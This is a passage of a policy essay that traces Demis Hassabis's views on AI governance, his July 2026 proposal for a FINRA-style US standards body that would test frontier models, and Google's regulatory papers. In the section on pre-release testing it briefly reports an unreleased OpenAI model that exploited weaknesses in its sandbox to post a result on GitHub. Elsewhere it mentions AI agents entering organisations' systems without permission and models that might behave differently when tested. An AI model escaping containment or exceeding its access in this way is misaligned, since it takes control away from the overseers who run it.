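His tone changed most clearly between 2024 and 2025. In early 2024 he was pleased with the Bletchley summit and hoped for a broad consensus on how people should use AI. A year later, the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint declaration at the Paris summit, and Hassabis told Axios that the decline in cooperation "doesn't bode well". Axios noted that he had no specific plan for reversing it. Fifty-eight countries, including China, France and India, called in Paris for better coordination on AI governance, according to AFP's *International agreement on AI 'hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025). US Vice President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

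He repeated the complaint for more than a year. In June 2025 he told the festival audience in London that cooperation was looking "quite difficult", and he told Levy that the geopolitical questions might be trickier than the technical ones. At Davos he called international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment". In April 2026 he said it was "sort of crazy" that the most consequential technology in history was arriving while the international system was so fragmented. He raised the subject in answer to very different questions, so the interviewers' choice of questions explains this change less easily than it explains the panel's disappearance from his remarks.

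He also began to ask for less. In early 2024 he called for broad consensus, by June 2025 for agreement "at least on some basic principles", and in 2026 for a set of minimum standards. One can read this as realism, because states that will not accept inspectors may still accept a short list of shared tests.

Hassabis had used climate change in 2023 to argue for urgency, but his later remarks on it suggest a wider doubt about collective action. In April 2025 he told Perrigo that he did not expect countries to act together quickly enough on the climate to make a meaningful difference, and that new technology, some of it developed with AI, would have to solve the problem. Technology is a much less promising solution for the governance of AI, because even if it makes a model easier to control or test, it cannot make a rival country adopt the test.

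The regret rests on a claim he made on almost every one of these occasions, that rules for AI must be international because the systems cross borders. He told Levy that restricting AI in one area "doesn't really help" the overall safety of what the world builds. His own account of the industry partly undercuts this claim. He told Stebbings that three or four leading laboratories were starting to pull away from the rest. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all subject to American law, so a single national rule could bind most of the companies at the frontier. But in the same interview he said that open-source developers were only about six months behind. If that is right, a national rule would govern the most advanced models for about half a year before others could offer something similar without obeying it. That could be enough time to fix a security flaw that a new model had exposed, but not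 to prepare for a permanent change in what terrorists can do.

He was more consistent about domestic rules. On the August 2024 podcast he said that regulators should be "nimble", because AI rules written five years earlier would have been written for a different technology. He proposed first updating existing rules in fields such as health and transport, as governments had done for the internet and mobile phones, while testing frontier systems. He thought regulation based on the test results might make sense in a couple of years. In 2025 he asked for "smart, adaptable regulation". At Stanford in June 2026, McDowell reported, he wanted it to be "fleet-footed" and warned of a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories. These adjectives are compatible with strict or weak rules, since a regulator that can act quickly might use that speed to ban a model or to drop a requirement.

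Through the first half of 2025, Hassabis consistently supported international cooperation but was vague about how it should work. He did not contradict his October 2023 proposal, but in the first-hand record he had stopped making it. In early 2026 he became specific again, suggesting a joint research effort in January and March and a monitoring agency in April. He did not connect the two or say which should come first. His belief that such bodies are needed seems not to have changed, but after 2023 he did not present the three institutions as a plan with an order.

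Soon afterwards, he and Amodei used the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, to call for a coalition led by the United States, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. This was in tension with the principle itself, but it need not contradict what he had said at Davos about the West acting alone. A pause by some countries fails if the others carry on, whereas a safety standard can start with a few countries and spread as companies elsewhere adopt it to sell into their markets. Still, a US-led coalition was a different starting point from the UN-level discussion he had hoped for in 2024. The watchdog he proposed in July also started with the United States, and Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) described it as answerable to the American government.

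## The July 2026 plan for a US-led standards body

On 14 July 2026, in the essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called on the United States to create a standards body that would test the most capable AI models before release. The essay is far more specific than any of his earlier statements on oversight. It models the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, and does not mention the IPCC, CERN or the IAEA.

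Hassabis signed the essay as chief executive of Google DeepMind but posted it on his own accounts, and Axios called it a personal manifesto. Others treated it as the company's position. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, referred to it as Google's proposal.

### What prompted it

In June 2026 the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established rules on what it had to prove. OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment, so it agreed to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in July, after talks and testing with the Commerce Department. Hassabis told Axios that the crackdown on Anthropic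 was "a bit of a wake-up call".

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the freeze was separate from the executive order on advanced AI that the White House had issued at the start of June, a day before OpenAI published its blueprint for federal rules.

The freeze gave every leading laboratory a commercial reason to want rules, since a company can plan for a 30-day test but not for a sudden order. The freeze probably affected the essay's timing and reception more than its content. Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration, the heads of rival laboratories and European officials before he published, so he must have begun before the freeze or very soon after it. The administration officials included Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Michael Kratsios, a senior technology adviser to President Trump, according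 to 凤凰网's *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

In the essay, Hassabis argued that companies and countries were in an intense race and that frontier AI was advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He wrote that models already posed problems for cybersecurity and might soon pose nuclear and biological dangers. He told Axios that open-source models, which no government could recall, might have all of these dangerous capabilities within 18 months.

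### How FINRA works

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, licenses the people who work in them, watches daily trading for manipulation and insider dealing, and resolves disputes. It is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explained. It has more than 3,000 member firms. It took its present name in 2007, but its main predecessor dates from 1939.

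FINRA's authority comes from federal law. A firm that trades securities for the public must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, and with few exceptions must also join FINRA. When FINRA wants a new rule, it files a draft with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks a rule, and expulsion usually ends the firm's business with the public. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can remove its directors. The industry therefore funds and carries out the policing under the supervision of a public agency.

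A counterpart for AI would need a similar law before it could compel anyone to join. Separate laws let agencies other than the SEC oversee self-regulatory organisations for futures trading and for the reliability of the electricity grid. Kahn (2026) therefore overstated the point in *A FINRA for AI?* by writing that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to such bodies. The grid is the better precedent for a voluntary scheme that becomes compulsory. Power companies set up a council in 1968 to write voluntary reliability standards, and Congress gave such standards legal force in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people.

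### From a voluntary test to a required pass

Hassabis wanted a board that included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He told Axios that most board members should be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would have to hire world-class specialists and buy enough computing power for large-scale testing. It would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security.

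The body would decide which models count as "Frontier-class" by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. The European Union mainly uses computing power instead. Developers can estimate computing power before training begins, so regulators can learn early that a model will cross the threshold. Benchmarks can identify a dangerous model that was trained with little computing power, but only after it has been built and tested.

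Suppose a company has finished a model called Larch and plans to release it on 1 October. Larch scores above the thresholds, which makes it a Frontier Model and the company a Frontier Lab. The body would encourage the company to publish technical details of Larch, protect its computers well, vet key staff and fund enough safety research.

In the voluntary phase, the company could share Larch with the body "up to 30 days before release", so from 1 September. That wording sets a maximum, but Kahn reported it as "at least 30 days", which would be a much stronger commitment. Sharing Larch on 29 September would satisfy Hassabis's version but not Kahn's.

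The testers would measure how much Larch could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. They would also give it long tasks to do by itself and watch for deception or attempts to get round its safeguards. Other checks would cover good practice, such as whether Larch puts a digital watermark on the images it generates and reasons in words that people can read. Hassabis had asked for readable reasoning in April, when he told Stebbings that models should not communicate in a private machine language.

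Say the testers find that Larch can break into a common type of hospital server. The company could postpone the release, train Larch to refuse such requests or restrict it to vetted customers. During the voluntary phase it could also release the model unchanged and on time, because Hassabis proposed no penalty. He also did not say whether the body would publish its findings. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", Larch would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States. If somebody discovered a critical weakness after release, the company would work with the body to fix it.

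Hassabis wanted the tests updated "perhaps quarterly to start". Testers would retire any benchmark that had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between models. They would at first write tests in consultation with the laboratories, and later write their own and keep them secret, because a company that has seen the questions can train a model to answer them without making it any safer.

This process would not cover what Larch did inside the company before September. In July 2026 OpenAI described an unreleased model it had been testing internally. Kahn reported that the model had received conflicting instructions about where to post a result. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the result on GitHub. OpenAI paused deployment of the model and built new safeguards. A test in the last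 month before release would have come too late to prevent that incident. Nguyen and colleagues therefore wanted evaluators to have access to internal systems as well.

The rising thresholds could open another gap. If the body raised them each time the best models improved, a free model released a year after Larch might fall below them and go untested, even though it could break into the same hospital servers. Hassabis's 18-month warning was about open-source models catching up in this way. The body could close the gap by setting some fixed thresholds for particular dangerous skills.

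The most far-reaching power the essay proposes for the body, mentioned in half a sentence, is to coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs" if the situation became serious enough. Hassabis did not say who would decide that this was necessary. The testers would also need different information to oversee a slowdown, because examining finished models does not reveal what a company is training. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) set the essay beside "Plan A", a blueprint in which several researchers call for countries to coordinate a delay to superintelligence. Hassabis, by contrast, proposed a slowdown only as a contingency.

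Government oversight is especially important because American competition laws generally forbid rivals to agree to hold back their products. Courts have shielded some conduct by financial self-regulators from these laws because the SEC supervises it, and an AI body might need similar protection before its members could agree to slow down without legal risk.

### What changed since 2023

| | October 2023 | July 2026 |
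|---|---|---|
| Membership | International, with no countries named | An American body; foreign models come under its rules if their makers deploy them in the United States |
| Order | A scientific panel, then joint research, then perhaps audits | Voluntary tests, then a required pass, with the American effort as the starting point for international standards |
| Powers | Audits, with no penalty named | Keeping a model off the US market; possibly coordinating a slowdown |
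| Funding | Not specified | Mostly industry |

In 2023 Hassabis had wanted to start with international agreement. He now wanted to start with testing, within months, and thought an American success might "spur" such agreement. His stated reason was that the United States had the economic and technical standing to take the first step. His forecasts suggest another reason, because he now thought AGI was "probably only a few short years away" and a panel would be a slow way to begin.

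The new plan fits better with what Hassabis told Stebbings in April, when he imagined national institutes testing models and sending their results to an international body. A US standards body could be the first of those institutes, though the essay doesn't present it that way or name an international body for it to report to.

In private, Hassabis apparently still had the IAEA in mind. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August, citing people familiar with the matter, that he had likened the proposed organisation to it when talking to others in the field. 凤凰网's summary of the report wrongly describes the IAEA, an agency of states, as non-governmental. The error matters because the July plan would create a private body overseen by one government. That body would examine a dangerous technology, as the IAEA does, but its membership and oversight would be different. If the account is accurate,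 Hassabis saw the plan as a version of the last step of his 2023 proposal, and in the published text he chose a comparison that Washington would like better.

The plan includes little of Hassabis's earlier proposals for counterparts of the IPCC and CERN. The standards body would develop tests, but it would not bring rival governments to a shared view of the evidence, which was the reason for starting with a panel like the IPCC. Near the end of the essay, Hassabis called for rigorous scientific methods and for "bringing the best minds together", which recalls his comments about CERN, but he did not propose a laboratory.

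### Supporters and rival plans

People who seldom agree praised the essay. Altman and Elon Musk, both competitors of Google, called it thoughtful. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, endorsed the idea, as did Suleyman, who by then ran Microsoft's AI division. *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, by Peers, also names the investors Ashton Kutcher and Chamath Palihapitiya as supporters. David Sacks, President Trump's former chief adviser on AI and an opponent of most technology regulation, preferred the idea to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

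Support for the plan is as hard to interpret as support for a scientific panel was in 2023. As Sacks's reason shows, it can come from opponents of binding rules as well as from people who want them. Yoshua Bengio saw the pragmatic case for a voluntary start, but he asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system and for independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Hassabis had made the move to a mandatory system conditional on the tests working, but he had not said who would judge that or by what date.

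Amodei had published a stricter plan about a month earlier. He wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with the power to block model releases from the agency's first day. Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a US-led international forum modelled on the IAEA, which would certify countries as well as companies and reward compliance with access to models and markets, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

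An aviation-style agency would avoid the long voluntary phase and the reliance on company money. But it would need a new law and a staff of experts on government pay, and an administration that publicly rejected "an FDA for AI" was unlikely to support it. The government already had a tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is the American AI safety institute. But its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reported that it was thought to have lost influence in struggles within the administration. Hassabis had praised AI safety institutes in 2024, but his essay does not name CAISI.

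### Why China would comply

A Chinese company that wanted American customers would have the same reason as an American one to take the test. Kahn compared the possible effect to the US Food and Drug Administration's, whose decisions regulators in many other countries rely on. If the tests were demanding enough, buyers everywhere could come to expect a pass.

Medicines have to be physically shipped across a border, but a developer can publish a model's weights online for anyone to download. The United States could forbid American cloud providers and businesses to run a model that had not passed the body's tests. That would affect most commercial use, but it would not stop a criminal with enough computing power of their own. This gap became a pressing concern within a week of the essay, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model almost equal to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic,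 and President Xi Jinping restated his support for open-source AI.

A Chinese company would also have more to lose from the test itself. It would have to give an unreleased model to a body that worked with US government laboratories, and American companies would be unlikely to accept such a demand from Beijing. Kahn pointed to an even harder case, in which a government builds a powerful model for its own military and does not care about selling it in the United States.

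The plan can do some good without China. As long as American companies build the most capable models, American testing would find most new dangers first. It would also give diplomats a working method to discuss, whereas in 2023 they had only the idea of one. The slowdown clause is harder to defend if China doesn't take part. A halt by the West alone would be useless by the argument Hassabis made at Davos, and his essay offers China nothing in return for joining one.

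Nguyen and colleagues expected the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards, and they proposed reserving seats for allied governments. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book on Google DeepMind, argued in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that Europe would have to follow the American lead. Both may be right, since a government can adopt a standard because its companies need the American market and still resent having had no part in writing it.

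### Who pays the testers

Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Kahn also cited SLCG Economic Consulting, a firm that advises securities lawyers, on FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year, while SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. FINRA's total doesn't depend on SLCG's judgement, but the figure of 13 does, and SLCG has an interest in the matter because its clients sue brokerages.

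Nguyen and two colleagues compared the proposed body to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They noted that FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, much as Hassabis wanted for his board, but that people still worry about the public governors' conflicts of interest. Two of the three writers had held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute.

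An AI body would be more vulnerable than FINRA to members withdrawing. FINRA has thousands of members, and none of them can leave without giving up its business. The AI body might have four or five large funders, and during the voluntary phase any of them could respond to a bad result by withdrawing its money and its models, even if the board were independent.

Nguyen and colleagues proposed dividing the work among three groups. People paid entirely from outside the industry would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment. Research institutes and civil rights groups with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations. The companies would also commit money and access for several years in a single agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw one or the other. This answers the objection better than a majority on the board does,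 although somebody outside the industry would have to fund the people who define the terms.

One strong argument for industry funding is that most people who know how to test frontier models work for AI companies, at salaries governments rarely match. A poorly funded public tester might therefore miss dangers, even if it were independent.

Critics also suspected the leading companies of wanting rules that would keep smaller rivals out. Axios pointed out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that certification would require. Hassabis exempted non-frontier models, which would protect most start-ups and universities. The burden would fall on the few newcomers that reached the frontier, which are the companies most likely to threaten the incumbents.

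### What a test can show

A test can reveal a dangerous ability, but it can't prove that a model has none. If Larch misbehaves with probability *p* on each task, independently, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If testers see no failure in 3,000 tasks, they can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 3/*n*, or one in 1,000. A model just under that limit would still misbehave nearly 1,000 times a day on average if it handled a million tasks a day. Even this estimate assumes that customers' tasks resemble the testers' and that Larch behaves the same way when it is being tested.

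Nguyen and colleagues wrote that "there is no settled science of frontier assessment". Models soon reach top scores on existing benchmarks, developers publish results without stating the uncertainty, and a certificate goes out of date when the company changes the model. They recommended certifying a company's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model, and stating openly that early results are provisional.

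Hassabis's plan partly addresses this. Frequent updates and secret tests would make the results harder to game, and requiring models to pass only once the tests had been shown to work would avoid writing a bad test into law. But if the science stays unsettled, the condition for mandatory testing may never be met, and the scheme would remain voluntary because the models are hard to assess.

A body that tested every leading model would also gather valuable secrets. Its findings might serve as instructions for an attack, and foreign spies would want both the findings and the models. Nguyen and colleagues suggested deciding in advance which results would be public, which only the laboratory would see, and which the government would classify.

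### Towards a private authority

Washington seemed ready to adopt the idea for a time. Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the White House was reviewing a proposal, which Bessent had helped develop, for an AI self-regulatory organisation under the SEC. Less than three weeks later, Hassabis stepped down as head of Google DeepMind. A Google spokesperson told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had chosen to spend more time on scientific breakthroughs and the future of AGI.

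The White House's draft executive order then failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed new AI rules. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

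Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed a joint standards body even before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for a slower pace of AI development and for companies to coordinate on testing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Hassabis, Altman and Musk supported the call for a slowdown. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that had come from Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, had just accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needed guardrails but objected to who was writing them.

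On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would certify auditors and set standards for external testing before release, for reporting safety incidents and for carrying out the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to CAISI and others. 李 reported that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations.

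The plan copies FINRA's industry funding but leaves out the public agency that approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. Without that agency, Gomez's objection is stronger, and an agreement to slow down would carry more legal risk. If Larch failed such an authority's test, its makers could still release it unless a law or their contract with the authority stopped them.

Hassabis returned to the international side of his proposal on 14 October at an AI summit in Dublin, where he called for an international organisation to set standards for the development and safe use of AI, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026). He said it should run a certification process proportionate to the risks and adapt quickly enough not to hold back innovation. He described recent attempts by AI agents to enter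 real organisations' computer systems without permission as early warnings, and thought that serious incidents could follow within a year or two. He again named no members and did not explain how the organisation would relate to the authority that Google was helping to set up.

In July, Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the American body working "before year-end". It had apparently not launched by early December 2026. Even if the companies meet that deadline, their planned authority will lack the federal oversight he asked for.

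## What Google asked governments for

In its main policy papers from May 2023 to June 2026, Google asked governments to rely on existing regulators, agree on technical standards and accept one another's tests. It did not ask for an AI counterpart of the IPCC, CERN or the IAEA. In June 2026 it proposed a new regulator for frontier models, 19 days before Hassabis published a similar plan of his own.

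### The case for existing regulators

Google set out its position in *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, five months before the *Guardian* interview. It wanted each regulator to explain how its existing powers applied to AI, update its enforcement and report where it lacked the capacity to do its job. Google also accepted some new duties for "high-risk" systems, those intended for uses that could seriously harm people or property or cut off essential services. Developers would have to document these systems, have independent experts (who could be the company's own employees) assess the risks, and disclose the results. They would face proportionate penalties for breaking the rules.

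In June 2023 Google responded to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that had asked how to hold AI systems accountable. Google supported "a hub-and-spoke approach" rather than a "Department of AI". The hub would be the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards, and the spokes would be the regulators of finance, health care and other sectors. Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023) contrasted this with the position of Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wanted a new agency to license the technology.

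There is a strong case for Google's approach. A hospital might use a language model to summarise patients' records, and a bank might use the same model to assess loan applications. The health regulator knows what evidence a medical product needs, and the bank regulator knows how lenders discriminate. A department of AI would have to learn both subjects or keep consulting those regulators, and each company might have to answer to two regulators for one product. Much of the harm is also already illegal. For example, a bank that refuses loans because of race breaks the law whether or not it uses AI.

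Technical standards have a different advantage because they can apply across borders without a treaty. ISO 42001, which Google recommended, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. A company can earn a certificate once and show it to customers and regulators in many countries. Governments can refer to the standard in their own rules, and the standards body can revise it without waiting for a legislature. However, an ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop, which is slow compared with the pace of frontier AI.

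NIST was a weak hub. Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'*, which supported Google's proposal, pointed out that NIST had already published a framework for managing AI risks. But companies could ignore that framework, and the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* noted that NIST had no authority to enforce rules. Relying on sector regulators also left a gap. A model that can help someone design a dangerous virus is a threat before any bank or hospital buys it, and no sector regulator is responsible for its developer.

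Hassabis's October 2023 proposal was mostly about dangers in that gap, so it was compatible with hub-and-spoke regulation. A health regulator could check medical AI while an international agency checked frontier models. However, Google's plan offered little to a government worried about frontier models.

### Agreement among allies

Google's *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (Walker, 2023) said that some challenges might require new institutions, such as a Global Forum on AI that leading companies could form. It would be modeled on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which technology companies share digital fingerprints of terrorist material so that each can find copies on its own services. Such a forum can spread good practice quickly, but it depends on companies being willing to join and act.

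The policy agenda recommended that governments adopt common approaches based on the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. Google also wanted trade agreements to discourage countries from treating foreign AI differently. It addressed most of this advice to "allies and partners". Hassabis, by contrast, soon hoped for discussion at UN level, which would include China.

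In the autumn Google praised a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. The G7 countries agreed the code's eleven actions on 30 October 2023, six days after the *Guardian* published its interview with Hassabis. Walker (2023) wrote in an opinion article for The Hill that the code would provide "a strong and consistent framework". In *An opportunity agenda for AI*, Walker (2023) then listed the code and a new UN advisory body among the efforts already under way, and argued that it was time to "widen the aperture" to AI's benefits.

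Pichai made a similar request at the Paris summit in February 2025, with Hassabis in the audience. In his speech, *The AI Action Summit* (Pichai, 2025), he asked for policy that addressed risks without holding back innovation, filled gaps in existing law and was "aligned across countries". He did not name an international body to coordinate that policy.

Both men wanted countries to agree on rules, but for different reasons. Pichai warned that AI could not flourish under a patchwork of regulations, which is a commercial reason as well as a public one. Hassabis mainly argued that a safety rule in one country does little if dangerous systems can come from another. If every country adopted the same weak rules, or none, that would solve Pichai's problem but not Hassabis's.

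#### Testing at home

The following month, Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) gave the Trump administration the company's most detailed ideas on international testing. Google wanted the United States to promote a norm of "home government" testing for models with abilities that matter to national security. Suppose American officials test a new version of Gemini to see whether it could help with biological weapons. Under what Google called a "test once, run everywhere" approach, Japan would accept the result through a reciprocity agreement, and Google could offer the model there without another government test.

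The arrangement has advantages. The United States knows a great deal about nuclear and biological weapons that it would never share with an international inspectorate, and a company would have to show its secrets to only one government. But Japan would have to trust testers with a stake in the outcome. In a single submission, Google suggested having the Commerce Department lead the testing and giving more resources to efforts by that department and others to promote American AI exports.

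Under Google's plan, countries would accept one another's AI tests, but unlike Hassabis's April 2026 idea, it had no international body above the national testers. In aviation, by contrast, countries accept one another's aircraft certificates only if the certificates meet minimum international standards.

The submission also contained Google's clearest objection to the kind of power a monitoring agency might need. Google argued that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models". That position is compatible with an agency that only collects reports, but not with one that can halt a training run. The OECD was the only intergovernmental body Google discussed by name, and Google wanted the United States to argue there for frameworks that reflected American values. Google also complained that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate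 attention to the risks" of AI.

### Research and the Frontier Model Forum

Google came closer to Hassabis's proposal on joint research, but it asked for something much looser than CERN. In May 2023 it recommended more money for national and multinational research centres, and shared computing power and data for academics and smaller companies in allied countries. It also wanted governments to fund AI safety research together with the leading laboratories. The plan would mostly help researchers with their own separate projects, and none would gain a right to examine Gemini.

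In its 2023 recommendations, Google asked for "competition safe harbors", meaning legal protection for companies that work together on safety research. Without it, rivals that compare their unreleased models risk being accused of collusion. Hassabis later proposed a standards body that might coordinate a slowdown, which a safe harbour for research would not cover.

Two months after proposing a company-led forum, Google founded one with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum develops shared safety practices, supports research and lets its members exchange information about threats. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. On 25 October 2023, the day after the *Guardian* published Hassabis's interview, the four founders and several philanthropic donors announced a safety research fund of just over $10 million, less than a hundredth of CERN's annual spending. The money was mainly for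 independent researchers.

Safety researchers don't need a facility like CERN's 27-kilometre tunnel, and $10 million can pay for many tests of models that the public can already use. The difference in access matters more than the difference in funding, because the forum's members decide what to reveal and to whom, and no government has a vote. Google could therefore support a good deal of shared research through the forum while keeping control of its models, which it might have had to give up under a counterpart of CERN.

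### Manyika at the United Nations

Another Google executive, James Manyika, helped to write a plan much closer to Hassabis's. Manyika is a senior vice president who oversees Google Research and the company's work on technology and society. On 26 October 2023, two days after the *Guardian* interview appeared, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, announced a 39-member advisory body on AI. Manyika co-chaired it with Carme Artigas, then a Spanish minister for digital affairs. The members served in a personal capacity, so Manyika did not represent Google.

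Guterres had said in June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. The technology industry was less keen. In March 2024 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group with Google among its members, commented on the interim report of the advisory body, which a Google executive co-chaired. CCIA (2024) agreed that fragmented governance would cause problems but argued that "rigid and prescriptive governance" would be premature and ineffective in such a fast-moving field. The comment also had to suit many other companies, so it is only indirect evidence of what Google wanted.

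The advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. It recommended a scientific panel of independent experts from many disciplines, and the UN set one up the following year. The panel would report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, and publish shorter studies in between, a much faster schedule than the IPCC's. The advisory body also recommended a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, and a fund to help countries that lacked computing power and data.

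It did not recommend an agency like the IAEA for the time being. It said governments might need a stronger institution able to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Hassabis had suggested a similar sequence.

#### What Hassabis and Manyika wrote together

Hassabis and Manyika had each put their name to proposals for a scientific panel and a possible later agency, but they mentioned neither when they wrote together. *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2024), published in *Fortune* two months after the UN report, called for industry to work with governments, universities and civil society, including on "a regulatory framework that fosters innovation". They also wanted philosophers, social scientists and national scientific academies to join the discussion. Most of the article is about scientific discovery,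 so little can be inferred from its omission of international bodies.

Their next joint text is more revealing because it concerns how Google governs its own AI. On 4 February 2025, they announced new AI principles on the company's blog. The 2018 version listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. In the new version, Google dropped the list and promised human oversight, testing and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

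Hassabis and Manyika argued in the post that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. They did not propose an international institution. A coalition of democracies is consistent with Google's advice about allies and with the American starting point that Hassabis chose in July 2026. It is less consistent with the three international bodies that NDTV quoted him as wanting that month, if the quotation is genuine.

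### A regulator for frontier models

On 25 June 2026, Walker (2026) announced a change in Google's position in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) keeps the old approach for most AI, leaving matters such as privacy and child safety to existing laws. For frontier models, it proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO), which industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee.

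Fifteen months after arguing against checkpoints on model development, Google wanted a body to verify companies' safety practices before they launched frontier models in the United States. It cited recent advances in models' capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, which posed dangers that hub-and-spoke regulation was poorly suited to catch.

#### How it would work

A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. At first, the threshold for a frontier model could be 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, ten times the European Union's figure. NIST or FARO would then replace that threshold with a test of whether a model could meaningfully assist cyberattacks or give expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

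Each developer would publish its own safety framework, stating which risks it looks for, what it does when a model becomes dangerous and how it protects the model's weights. Independent auditors would check once a year whether the developer had followed its framework. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would attest to FARO that it had followed the framework and tested the model to appropriate standards. Audits of the models themselves could come later, once FARO had adopted technical standards for them.

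Suppose the makers of Larch, the imaginary model that can break into hospital servers, release it in FARO's first year. An auditor should notice if their framework requires a test for such attacks and they skip it. But if the framework never mentions hospital servers, they can truthfully attest that they followed it, and the auditor has no agreed standard for judging their testing inadequate. Federal agencies might still find the problem, because Google also wanted developers to give those agencies early access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive areas.

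The auditors would work from standardised sets of documents. A company could respond to their findings and plan corrections before they finished a report, which would go to FARO in confidence. Secrecy makes sense for a report that describes an unrepaired weakness. But customers and journalists could not tell a company with excellent audits from one with many failures unless FARO published at least a grade.

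#### The precedents Google chose

To support its proposal, Google listed private bodies that it said make binding rules under government supervision. FINRA and the electricity grid's standards organisation fit that description, but the American Medical Association does not, because it is a voluntary association and state boards license doctors.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, also on the list, would be a stricter model than FINRA. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal discredited the accounting profession's self-regulation. The SEC appoints its members, and most of its money comes from publicly traded companies, not from the audit firms it inspects. Google proposed a FARO board that combined independent directors with industry representatives, but did not say which group should have the majority or who should appoint them.

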